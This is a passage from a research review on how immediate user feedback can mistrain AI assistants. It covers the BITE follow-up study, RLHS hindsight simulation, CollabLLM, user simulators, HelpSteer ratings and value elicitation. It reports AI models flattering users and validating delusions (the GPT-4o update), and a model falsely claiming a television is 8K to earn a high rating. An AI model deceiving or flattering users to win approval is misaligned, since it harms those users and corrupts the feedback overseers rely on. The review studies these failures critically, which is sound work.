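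OpenAI ran into this problem with the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that a version known internally as HH won live tests because users returned more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was too flattering, but management approved it, and OpenAI withdrew the update soon after release. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a forum post, argues that such tests have probably not shaped models much so far because each one only settles which of two versions to keep, but the single choice to release HH was enough to do harm.

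Developers also can't take frequent use as evidence that a person is doing well. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, describes a month-long study by OpenAI and MIT of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may use it more, so this doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them.

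### BITE, a browser extension that asks twice

Follow-up questions are hard to time, because a fixed delay will be too short for some decisions and too long for others. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a Chrome extension called BITE that tries to ask just after the user has acted. It works with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and it collects ratings but does not train any model on them.

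First, a language model (Llama 3.1 70B) sorts each conversation by topic. In a check on 200 public conversations, it chose the right topic 77% of the time. BITE covers nine topics that often lead to action: shopping, jobs, travel, homework, email drafting, relationships, restaurants, fitness and productivity. If the conversation fits one of them, the user sees a small pop-up and can either ignore it or rate the reply from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, accuracy, relevance, trust, clarity and harmfulness.

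BITE then waits for a related email. When the user opens a message in Gmail, the model sorts it by topic too. If the topic matches that of an earlier conversation, BITE divides the number of distinct words the two texts share by the number of distinct words in both combined. A result above 0.5 counts as a match. If someone had asked for help planning a holiday, for example, the intended trigger would be a booking confirmation.

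After a match, BITE shows the user the original question and reply and asks whether the conversation influenced their decision and whether they would now rate it differently. It also asks permission to share their browsing history, limited to relevant websites and the period between the conversation and the email. None of the record of sites, times and page titles leaves the user's computer unless they agree.

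This consent is better than a general permission given on the first day, because the user knows roughly what they did in those two days and why the researchers want to see it. Most participants in the trial were comfortable with it, though three of the eight wanted finer control, such as approving individual pages. But the consent step covers only browsing. To find a match, BITE has to read conversations on the tracked sites and emails as the user opens them, although users can pause it or exclude websites.

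### What the trial found

Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart.

| Quality rated | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above .1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | .045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above .1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | .068 |
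| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | .083 |

Trust fell in 32 of the 40 cases where it changed. Gebreegziabher and colleagues treat this as their clearest result, and the interviews suggest how it can happen. One participant relied on ChatGPT when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed. Another participant instead raised the scores for relevance and accuracy after discussing a school project and then reading several papers.

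The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. A p-value of .045 means that, if trust had not really shifted, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4.5% of the time. But the researchers compared five qualities, which made it more likely that at least one would show such a difference by chance. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of .05 by the number of comparisons, so a result here would need a p-value below .01, and none comes close. The pop-up also asked about helpfulness, the question most like a thumbs-up, but the published results omit it.

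The p-value for clarity, .068, is also odd. Clarity fell 29 times and never rose. If those were 29 independent judgments, each equally likely to rise or fall, the odds against all of them falling would be hundreds of millions to one, and the p-value would be tiny. The usual approximation for this test gives .068 when just four numbers all change in the same direction. The researchers probably compared averages for each participant, which would be a sensible precaution because one person's ratings tend to be similar. In that case the trial has at most eight data points, and the 29 drops may come from only four people.

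The mix of conversations also limits the result. Homework made up 69% of them. Conversations about relationships, jobs and fitness, which are closer to the life advice that concerns Anderson and colleagues, were rare. For homework, a later test would often be more informative than asking the student again.

An email also isn't good evidence that anyone acted. Gebreegziabher and colleagues describe it as a proxy and don't claim that it proves action. The matching rule makes it a poor proxy, because two texts can't match if one has more than twice as many distinct words as the other. A hotel confirmation with 80 distinct words would not match an itinerary with 300, even if the itinerary contained all 80. The rule works best on texts of similar length and wording, such as an email the assistant helped to draft, and opening such an email doesn't show how the advice turned out.

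Finally, the question itself may have changed the ratings, because asking people whether they would rate something differently suggests that they might have reason to. Participants also filled in a daily survey about their use of AI, and one said the repeated questions had made them more aware of how readily the assistant agreed with them. If first ratings were mostly 4s and 5s, they also had more room to fall than to rise. The trial had no control group to separate these effects from the effect of experience. A larger trial could send some follow-ups at random times, with no matching email, and ask for a fresh score without mentioning the first. If trust fell just as far in that group, acting on the advice would not explain the drop.

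## The case for showing raters simulated consequences

Asking real users again, as Anderson and colleagues suggest, takes weeks, and by then some of them will have acted on bad advice. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes simulating the consequences instead. In this method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model generates a plausible outcome of the user's decision, and the rater sees it before judging the reply.

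### How early verdicts reward false optimism

Someone who rates advice at the end of a chat has to predict how the advice will turn out, and much of what they know comes from the assistant. The assistant can therefore earn a better rating either by giving better advice or by making the user more hopeful, and training on the rating rewards both. Liang and colleagues call the result a positive illusion, in which the assistant invents or exaggerates good points and omits or plays down bad ones.

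Their main example is an online shop. A customer needs a television with 8K resolution, prefers the cheapest one that has it, and asks a chatbot about three models. The chatbot has these details, but the customer doesn't:

| Television | Price | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | 8K |
| B | $1,010 | not specified |
| C | $1,438 | 8K |

Liang and colleagues score the customer's decision with a utility rule. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an item that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable item scores the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid. Television C scores 1,438/1,438, or 1, and A scores 1,438/1,860, or 0.77. B scores −1 because nothing in its listing shows that it is 8K.

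A version of Llama 2 7B trained on immediate feedback told a customer that option B had 8K resolution and was the most affordable choice. The customer bought it and had reason to be pleased at the time. A version trained on hindsight feedback recommended option C instead.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

The difference between the two kinds of judgment can be written as two expected values. Let s be the true state of the world, which here means which televisions are 8K. Let z be what the user has in mind after the conversation, and let EU(s, z) be the utility to expect if the world is s and the user acts on z. Then:

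foresight value = sum over s of b(s | z) × EU(s, z)

hindsight value = sum over s of P(s | w) × EU(s, z)

In the foresight value, b is the user's belief about the world, which depends on z and therefore on what the assistant has just told them. In the hindsight value, P is the simulator's estimate, which depends only on w, the information the simulator has. If developers leave the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, the assistant's claims can't change that estimate. Those claims can still change what the user decides to do, which is why z remains in both formulas.

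This is also why an inaccurate simulator can help. Suppose the customer fully believes the false claim about B. If B were 8K, it would be the cheapest suitable television, so the false reply has a foresight value of 1. An honest reply leads the customer to buy C. If the customer thinks there is a 30% chance that B is also 8K, they may be overpaying, so C's expected score is 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.91, and the false reply gets the better rating.

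Now suppose the simulator doesn't have B's resolution either and also puts the chance at 30%. The honest reply still scores 0.91, but the false one falls to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1), or −0.4. The false reply would score higher only if the simulator put the chance above 87%.

Although the assistant can't alter the simulator's estimates, some errors in them still matter because it can steer users towards choices that the simulator overrates. If the simulator wrongly predicted that most new businesses thrive, training would reward an assistant for encouraging people to leave their jobs and start one, even if everything the assistant told them was true.

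The simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that a rater who sees far enough ahead will judge almost as if they had seen the whole future. For example, if each step counts for 90% as much as the one before and rewards lie between 0 and 1, stopping after 10 steps can distort the comparison between two replies by up to 3.1, but stopping after 50 can distort it by only up to 0.05. The proof doesn't cover errors in the simulation.

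### From a simulated purchase to a trained assistant

In the experiments, Llama 3.1 70B played the customer and simulated the outcomes. The customer asked about the products, and the assistant, either Llama 2 7B or Llama 3 8B, answered. The customer then reasoned through the conversation and chose to buy product A, B or C, or nothing. It was then shown the outcome, which in the main version was only whether the purchase met the requirement. After doing this with two shops, the customer picked the one with the better service. Liang and colleagues compared this with ordinary training, which left out the outcome.

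They collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training in each of three settings (shopping, restaurants and online courses). They trained some assistants with DPO, which works directly on the pairs, and others with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model and adjusts the assistant in small steps.

In the shop, ordinary training with PPO brought Llama 2's satisfaction rating to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but utility fell to −0.71, so the simulated customers would have done better to buy nothing. Hindsight training produced a lower rating of 0.41 but a higher utility of 0.18. Ordinary training with DPO reduced utility less than PPO did, to −0.51. This difference fits the usual account of overoptimisation, since PPO keeps searching for replies that score higher.

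Liang and colleagues also tried a much weaker simulator, using Llama 2 7B to generate the outcomes. Utility was still 0.12 with PPO, so most of the improvement remained. This is their best experimental evidence that the simulator doesn't have to be very good, at least in a shop.

Training on shopping alone also affected other tasks. On the TrustLLM trustworthiness tests, Llama 3 8B's average score for avoiding hallucination (made-up information) was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after ordinary training and 0.50 after hindsight training. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports further tests of the models trained on immediate feedback and concludes that this training systematically makes them more indifferent to the truth.

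### The study of 200 people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and gave half of them a chatbot with ordinary training and the other half a chatbot with hindsight training. Both were versions of Llama 3 8B trained with DPO. Each participant received a requirement for an item, could ask the chatbot about the required feature and the price, and decided whether to buy. They rated the chatbot straight away. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Buyers also chose whether to keep the item or return it, which the researchers used to measure regret.

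| Measure | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A developer who had only the immediate ratings would have judged the two chatbots almost equally good. Those ratings correlated significantly with utility after hindsight training but not after ordinary training, so immediate feedback may become more informative once an assistant has stopped misleading people.

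The differences in the other three rows are large, but the study covered only ten shopping scenarios, with replies generated in advance. The statistical tests treat the 200 participants as independent, although many read the same replies. Participants had no money at stake and no real need for a television. The outcomes they saw were correct, so the study doesn't show how well people judge when a simulated outcome may be wrong.

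Llama 3.1 70B made every comparison used in training, so no human ratings were involved. Liang and colleagues checked the model against people in ten scenarios, with 30 participants for each. Its preferred shop matched the majority's choice in all ten, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true match rate as low as about 74%, and comparing the model with the majority leaves out the participants who disagreed.

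Raters who learn only what happened to the item they bought may also reward an assistant that misled them about the alternatives. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Model A had them for $950 and model B for $770, but the hindsight-trained assistant recommended A as the only suitable one. The purchase scores 770/950, or 0.81, and the customer would be satisfied on learning that A's racks do adjust. Liang and colleagues also tested oracle hindsight, which gives the rater all the relevant information. A shop can provide that information, but someone who accepts a job never finds out how the one they turned down would have gone.

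### Simulating the rest of the conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, use simulation for a different problem. Ordinary training scores one reply at a time, which discourages an assistant from asking a question that would save the user trouble later. Their method continues the conversation several times with a simulated user, played by GPT-4o mini, and scores the result:

reward for a reply = average over simulated continuations of (task success − length penalty + engagement)

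Task success is measured by comparing the finished work with a reference, such as a published article or the correct answer to a mathematics problem. The length penalty rises to a maximum of 1 as the conversation gets longer, and a judge model scores engagement from 0 to 1. Simulating two turns ahead gave a good balance between better results and the computation required.

In one example, a user asks for code that splits a text file into words. An ordinary Llama model immediately wrote a program that also removed common words, which the user hadn't asked for, and the final code was wrong. CollabLLM asked about the details first. A judge model that assessed only the immediate reply rated the program higher because it looked more complete, but the questions scored much higher when judged by simulated continuations of the conversation.

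Wu and colleagues tested the method with 201 people, who wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of three assistants: Llama 3.1 8B, the same model with instructions to ask questions, or CollabLLM. People who used CollabLLM rated their documents 8.50 out of 10 on average. Compared with people who used plain Llama, they were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time. Llama with instructions worked less well than CollabLLM. It often asked unnecessary questions, and people spent 15.6% less time with CollabLLM.

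CollabLLM also sometimes asked too many questions. Some participants complained about having to repeat information. In a separate test, it answered 72% of unambiguous questions directly, compared with 90% for the original Llama.

CollabLLM's simulation ends with the conversation, so it leaves out what happens next. Someone may finish a personal statement quickly, like it, and still not get a place on the course. Liang and colleagues' simulation starts roughly where CollabLLM's stops, and a developer could use both.

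### Whether simulated users behave like people

Both methods rely on a language model to play the user, and newer work suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, with different simulated users and kept the rest of the training the same. One simulator was an ordinary model told to act like a user. Another had been trained further on real users' messages from WildChat.

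They then asked 283 people to write with two assistants side by side, following much the same procedure as Wu and colleagues. The assistant trained with the role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained one, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the simulator based on real messages won 58.1% against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained with role-play.

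The role-play training raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with the simulator used for training, but almost none of that improvement carried over to people. Suh and colleagues attribute this to role-playing models being too cooperative and predictable, whereas real users leave things out, rephrase confusingly and get frustrated.

This seems to conflict with CollabLLM, which also used a role-playing model but got better results with people. CollabLLM may have done better because it scored the simulated work against finished references, which gave training a fixed target beyond pleasing the simulated user. The two studies also used different models and rating methods, so neither result refutes the other. Both measured what people thought during or just after the writing session, so their own results rely on quick feedback.

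Liang and colleagues hope that hindsight simulation will improve as models become more capable. Suh and colleagues also found that larger role-playing models did not produce significantly better assistants, while larger simulators trained on real messages did. Capability therefore seems to help most when developers also have good data on how people behave.

In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) also have the simulated user rate the assistant. Gemini 3.1 Pro read WildChat conversations and wrote what each user had probably thought of each reply, along with a rating from 1 to 5. The researchers then trained Gemma 3 models to produce such thoughts and ratings before writing the user's next message.

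On 909 conversations that real users had rated, the simulators' ratings correlated with the users' own at 0.38 to 0.40. This is still a loose match, though higher than the 0.24 to 0.34 for models that had only received instructions. A small assistant trained on the simulated ratings met 41.4% of the requirements in WildBench's checklists, up from 28.8%. Ratings from a separate judge model gave about the same result, 41.1%, but took more than twice as much computing.

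This makes training cheaper but doesn't solve the problem that concerns Liang and colleagues. Naous and colleagues deliberately limited the simulated thoughts to things a user could notice, so a simulated customer would probably be delighted to hear that television B was 8K. A simulator that reproduces quick ratings more faithfully also reproduces their mistakes more faithfully. Developers can also use simulation for entirely different goals. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a recommendation system trained on predicted engagement, which could just as easily reward a habit that users would like to break.

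### Careers and relationships

Liang and colleagues' tasks all had a known right answer. A developer could catch the chatbot's false claims, such as whether a television is 8K, by checking the product table, without any simulation. Simulated hindsight would be more useful where no such table exists, as with a question about leaving a job or confronting a partner. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple query to a simulator may not be enough for decisions that unfold over many stages, and that the same outcome can be good for one person and bad for another.

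*Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) offers some support for judging replies by their long-term consequences. Its method projects those consequences and uses them to refine the reward. The method won over 70% of comparisons on average against the strongest alternative, but the comparisons used safety benchmarks and don't show whether the projected consequences would match what happens to real people.

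Other recent results give reasons to doubt that language models can simulate consequences accurately. In *Bias Cascade* (2026), models simulating people's behaviour got the direction of a social effect wrong between 21% and 35% of the time. Knowing about an effect was not enough to reproduce it. The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.847 when it only had to judge which way an effect would go, but 0.453 when it had to simulate it. *E2SIM* (2026), which covers simulations of everyday work and life over long periods, reports that models repeat themselves and lose track of earlier events even when given the full history. This is a problem for simulating someone's career, which can depend on those events.

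Simulated users may also be too decisive. *Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) notes that simulated shoppers hesitate and put off decisions less than real ones do. Many people who ask whether to leave a job will do nothing for months. A simulator that has them resign the next day would train the assistant on consequences that rarely happen.

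Outcome bias is a problem here too, since a single plausible simulated outcome can still mislead a rater. Liang and colleagues' method samples outcomes repeatedly, so good and bad luck should partly average out in training. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models*, instead predict several responses at once, with a probability for each. In their example, a seller can ask $90, with a 60% chance that the buyer accepts, or $80, with a 90% chance. Asking $80 brings in more expected revenue ($72, compared with $54 for asking $90), but a prediction that showed only the most likely response would favour asking $90.

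To train their model, Pham and colleagues replayed each action 50 times from the same point in a simulated conversation. In a negotiation test, customers' average utility was 261 with several predicted responses and 206 with one, after the same kind of training. The other parties were also language models, and Pham and colleagues used the predictions to choose what to say next, not to reward an assistant in training. But a rater could also be shown several predicted outcomes. Someone judging advice to confront a partner would then see the chances of a reconciliation and a break-up, instead of only the one the simulator happened to produce.

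Personal advice also makes it harder to keep the assistant's claims away from the simulator. In the shop, the simulator can ignore the conversation and work from the product details. When someone asks how to make up with a sister, nearly everything known about the quarrel is in the conversation. A developer could keep only the user's messages, but if the assistant has suggested that the sister is jealous, the user may start describing her that way too.

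## The case for asking people for fuller judgments

Raters who are shown a reply's likely consequences know more when they judge it, but they may still answer with a single click. Other researchers think the click is the main problem, because it doesn't record why people chose as they did, how much they cared or what they would have changed. They want to ask people for this information while the reply is still on the screen.

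Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, base their case for fuller judgments on how people help each other. A colleague who reads a draft paper points out which parts don't work and how to fix them, and someone choosing a job talks it over with family and friends. Users sometimes volunteer reasons and corrections in their ordinary messages, but most research on fuller judgments relies on people recruited to give them.

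### Separate ratings for separate qualities

The simplest step beyond a thumbs-up is to ask raters several questions instead of one. Researchers at Nvidia had trained a model on Open Assistant, a dataset made by volunteers, and found the model's replies mostly helpful but sometimes wrong, incoherent, oversimplified or too long. For *HelpSteer* (2023), they had contractors score replies from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with guidelines that defined every level. The resulting dataset has 37,120 scored pairs of prompts and replies. It is still in use, for example in *ORBIT* (2026), which tests a way of making a model more helpful, more coherent and less wordy at once without retraining.

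To turn the ratings into a training signal, developers train a reward model to predict all five numbers, penalising the square of each error, then combine the predictions using weights they choose. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and verbosity a weight of −0.2. A reply that scores 4 for both gets 3.2, while an equally correct reply that scores 1 for verbosity gets 3.8, so training favours the shorter one.

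Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, predicted ratings also have a fixed meaning. A predicted helpfulness of 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer can discard every training example rated below a chosen level.

The extra questions added less information than one might expect, though. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), a second round of data, correctness had a 0.94 correlation with overall helpfulness, up from 0.85 in the first round, so it alone accounts for about 88% of the variation in helpfulness. Verbosity's correlation with helpfulness fell from 0.26 to 0.06, apparently because raters had become less impressed by length, so the verbosity score holds information that the overall score doesn't.

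Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared a reward model trained on five ratings with one trained on helpfulness alone. On RewardBench, a test with 2,985 tasks in which the model picks the better of two replies, the five-rating model scored 92.4% and the helpfulness-only model scored 93.0%. Separate ratings give developers more control and make scores easier to interpret, but they did not make the reward model more accurate in this test.

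### Marks on particular passages

A low score for correctness doesn't show where the mistake is. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to solve this in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asking workers to mark the faulty passages. The workers read answers that a small model, T5-large, had written from reference texts. They marked anything irrelevant, repetitive, incoherent, false or unsupported by the texts, and noted missing information.

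Two workers rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a clause or sentence contained one. Wu and colleagues therefore trained one reward model to score the relevance of each clause and another to score the accuracy of each sentence. Each model gives a sound segment +1 and a faulty one −1, multiplied by 0.3 for relevance or 0.5 for accuracy. A third model scores the whole answer for completeness.

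In one of the paper's examples, a model is asked whether water boils faster at high altitudes. It first says that water takes longer to boil there. That sentence gets 0.3 for being relevant but loses 0.5 for being false, so it scores −0.2. The model then correctly adds that water boils at a lower temperature there, which scores 0.3 + 0.5, or 0.8. Ordinary RLHF would give the whole answer one score at the end, which wouldn't show which sentence was wrong.

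Wu and colleagues also trained a second version of the model on pairwise comparisons made by the same workers. On 200 test questions, people judged the answers from passage-level training more complete than the second version's 19.5% of the time and less complete 9.5% of the time. Training on comparisons also made the model's answers more irrelevant or repetitive than before, a problem that passage-level training avoided. Overall, people preferred the answers from passage-level training 30.5% of the time and the second version's 24.5% of the time, a gap that chance could easily produce with 200 questions.

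Specific questions seem easier to answer consistently. The completeness model agreed with people's judgments on 71% of pairs, while the reward model trained on general comparisons agreed on 57%, not far above guessing.

The weights matter a good deal. When Wu and colleagues doubled the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4, answers became almost a third shorter, but the share of sentences that the accuracy model classified as correct fell from 86% to 76%. Developers also need a new list of errors for each kind of task. The workers here could check every claim against a reference text, but personal advice rarely has one.

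### How strongly people prefer a reply

Raters can also report how much better one reply is than another. In HelpSteer2-Preference, they chose among "slightly better" (1 point), "better" (2) and "much better" (3), and gave a reason. They could reject both replies as invalid, but they couldn't call a tie because Wang and colleagues wanted them to look closely at small differences.

Meta's method for Llama 2 subtracts the points from the gap between the two replies' scores before calculating the Bradley–Terry penalty. Wang and colleagues instead multiply the penalty by the points, so a strong preference counts as if it had been collected three times. The table shows the penalty when the reward model already scores the preferred reply 1 higher than the other.

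| Method | Penalty if "slightly better" | Penalty if "much better" | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore strength | 0.31 | 0.31 | 91.5% |
| Subtract the points from the gap | 0.69 | 2.13 | 91.5% |
| Multiply the penalty by the points | 0.31 | 0.94 | 92.7% |

Preference strength therefore helped only with the right formula. Comparisons also revealed differences that ratings had missed. In 45.5% of pairs where both replies had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them.

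Counting how strongly people prefer a reply can change which one wins. Suppose 60 people slightly prefer reply A and 40 strongly prefer reply B. A wins a simple vote, but if each slight preference counts for 1 point and each strong one for 3, B wins by 120 to 60. A reward model trained on the votes would give A a 60% chance of being preferred, while one trained with the penalty multiplied by these points would give it 33%. The weighted result may well be better, for instance if the 40 noticed a dangerous error.

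But B's win depends on counting a strong preference as 3 points. If it counted for less than 1.5, A would win, and the ratings can't show which number is right. The economist Lionel Robbins made the general objection in the 1930s that nobody can observe two people's satisfaction on a common scale, so adding it up involves a value judgment. One person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", and people who know that strength counts have a reason to exaggerate. A developer could rescale each person's answers to the same average strength, but that assumes everyone cares equally on average, which is also a value judgment.

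Defenders of fuller judgments can reply that people routinely make rough comparisons of how strong preferences are, and that ignoring strength is also a choice, since it treats a mild preference and a serious objection as equal. Paid raters are also mainly judging how much better one answer is than another, which others can check, rather than reporting how strongly they feel.

Newer data suggests that the practical problem is real. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 graded comparisons from over 6,400 raters, covering general requests, science, code and 13 languages. Raters hired through one company, Scale AI, mostly chose "better", while those hired through another, Translated, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give firmer verdicts, but also that Translated's raters may have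 been given easier prompts, with less difference between replies. If the first explanation is right, adding up the points would give Scale AI's raters more influence for no good reason.

Nvidia's procedure also discards most of what the 40 people in the example felt. Three to five raters judge each pair, and only the three answers closest to each other count. If three raters slightly prefer A and two strongly prefer B, the result is a slight preference for A. This protects the data from careless raters, but the points then mostly record how large a difference the agreeing raters saw, and almost never how strongly a minority objected.

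Reward models trained on the new comparisons scored up to 82.4% on RM-Bench, a harder test than RewardBench. The previous best score on RM-Bench was 70.1%. A longer reply could still mislead the models. The one trained on the English data picked the correct reply 85% of the time when both replies were short, but only 60% when the incorrect one was longer. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) continues this work with a framework for training reward models on ordinal feedback, meaning grades that have an order but no known distance between them.

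### Written critiques and edits

Raters who explain their choices in writing can mention things that a rating scale leaves out, but written reasons are harder to train on. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues trained a model to write a comparison of two replies, as the raters had, before naming the better one. It scored 88.1% on RewardBench, while a version trained only to name the better reply scored 90.0%. They suspect that a model can infer why people prefer a reply more effectively than it can learn from their explanations, though they had fewer than 7,000 examples, written in no set format.

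For HelpSteer3, over 7,000 raters wrote critiques of 50 to 250 words, each opening with a phrase that graded the reply from not helpful to perfectly helpful. Other people then edited replies to address the criticisms and summarised their changes. This produced critiques of 81,642 replies and edited versions of 14,461.

Wang and colleagues used the data to train two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, one to write critiques of a reply and the other to revise the reply based on them. At first the editing model returned about 30% of replies unchanged. They corrected this with a reward model trained to prefer good edits to bad or missing ones. In use, an assistant drafts a reply, the critique model writes ten critiques, and the editing model revises the draft using up to three critiques in which the critique model identified something to improve.

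On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests with a GPT-4 model as judge, this raised the score of an ordinary Llama 3.3 from 62.4 to 74.8. A stronger Nvidia model, Nemotron, rose only from 85.0 to 87.0, which is within the margin of error. Nemotron reached 92.7 when the system produced many drafts and critiques and picked the best result, which meant generating about 16 times the usual amount of text. Picking the best of 16 drafts without critiques gave 88.5.

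The critiques helped on hard requests but not on easier ones. On Arena Hard, an editing model trained without critiques scored 84.5, slightly below Nemotron's unedited drafts, while a matching model trained with them scored 86.4. On the easier questions in AlpacaEval, the model without critiques did better, by 67.4 to 64.4. People compared the full system's replies with ordinary ones on 44 requests, and preferred the system's replies on 16, the ordinary ones on 7 and neither on 21. This is encouraging, but chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 about 9% of the time.

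Developers can also train an assistant on the revised replies, so that users don't have to wait for the extra steps. Nemotron's score rose from 85.0 to 88.4 after this training. Llama 3.3 improved far more, from 62.4 to 88.8, but its training replies began as drafts by Nemotron, so much of the gain may come from copying a stronger model.

### Letting a model ask the questions

A rating form's questions are fixed in advance and may leave out the important one. Someone who says they enjoy articles about tennis may want tournament news or help with their serve. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people to find out details like these.

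The study's 388 participants each considered one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Some spent five minutes responding to GPT-4, which asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions or made up examples for them to judge. Others wrote a paragraph about what they wanted or, for the articles, labelled existing examples.

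Everyone then judged a set of new cases. GPT-4 read what each person had written and estimated the probability that they would say yes to each case. Its score was the probability it gave the person's actual answer, so an estimate of 80% earned 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no.

Interviews beat written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the score also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs in all three subjects, although the result for moral questions was not statistically significant. Each method had only 20 to 30 people per subject, so the study could have missed modest differences. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less demanding.

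The interviews may have helped partly because people don't fully know their own preferences until they see a specific case. One participant wrote that email addresses should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Li and colleagues also found no sign in people's later answers that talking to GPT-4 had changed their views.

In this experiment, the answers went into GPT-4's prompt and did not change the model itself. A developer could also use such predictions to score replies in training, which would give each user something like a personal reward model.

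Later researchers have trained models to ask better questions. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes one successor, STaR-GATE, which teaches a model to seek more information when a request is ambiguous. Dou and Liu (2025), in *TO-GATE*, found that models trained this way still ask irrelevant questions. Their method generates good sequences of questions for the model to learn from and adds a summariser to keep the final reply relevant to the task. They report a 9.32% improvement on standard tests of preference elicitation.

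The best way to ask may also depend on the person. In the first study for *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), people's responses to being questioned seemed to vary more between users than between tasks. Three of the participants then used the paper's system, Ditto, for their own work over three days, in at least six sessions of 25 minutes or more, but three people are too few to establish much.

### Values, reasons and stories

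Preferences about particular replies may still not reveal the values behind them. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, define values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding criteria that are only a means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend will check that it is open, but the value is the intimacy they hope for.

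The participants were 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions a user might ask an assistant. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another came from a parent whose son refuses to do his homework, and the third was about the weapons carried by rioters on January 6.

A chatbot based on GPT-4 then asked what the assistant should take into account. If someone answered with a slogan, it might ask about a time they had lived by that value or a person they admired for it. It turned the answers into a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to, which the participant could correct. One card might tell an assistant to look for people with more life experience who could help the girl gain perspective, which is much more specific than "tradition". Almost all participants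 (97%) ended up with a card, including some who had begun with slogans such as "Abortion is murder". The process typically took 15 minutes.

Next, GPT-4 wrote stories in which someone moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether that person had become wiser. If most said yes, Klingefjord and colleagues drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, in which an arrow from a highly ranked value counts for more.

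This avoids having to compare how strongly people feel, because participants say only whether one value improves on another. The method also gave some weight to experience. About 60 participants who chose the abortion question had considered or had an abortion. The value they expressed most often, "informed autonomy", rose in the ranking as the researchers added more people's judgments, but fell slightly when the researchers counted votes instead. This result is promising, though it concerns one value on one question.

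Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt that the process had represented them well, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair place on the graph. The stories are a weaker part of the study because GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so some participants may have been agreeing with a persuasive story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Showing other participants the same change in reverse would be a useful check.

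They had not yet trained an assistant on the graph. They planned to identify the situation in a conversation, find the highest-ranked card for it, and have people or a judge model score how well each reply follows that card. An assistant might therefore follow one card when a user asks for advice and another when the user begins to panic.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) expands the idea into a programme for aligning institutions as well as AI, and treats the moral graph as one of several "thick models of value". *AI and My Values* (2026) used casual conversations instead of a special interview. A model inferred people's values from these conversations, and the participants judged the result. They often wanted an accurate picture of their values for their own reflection, but wanted to choose how much of it employers, friends or family could see.

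### Judgments made too early

People who favour fuller judgments accept that judgments given immediately can't show later consequences. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that they collected opinions about the graph, not about how an assistant trained on it would behave or affect society. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 against answers that people gave minutes later, before any of them had experienced the results.

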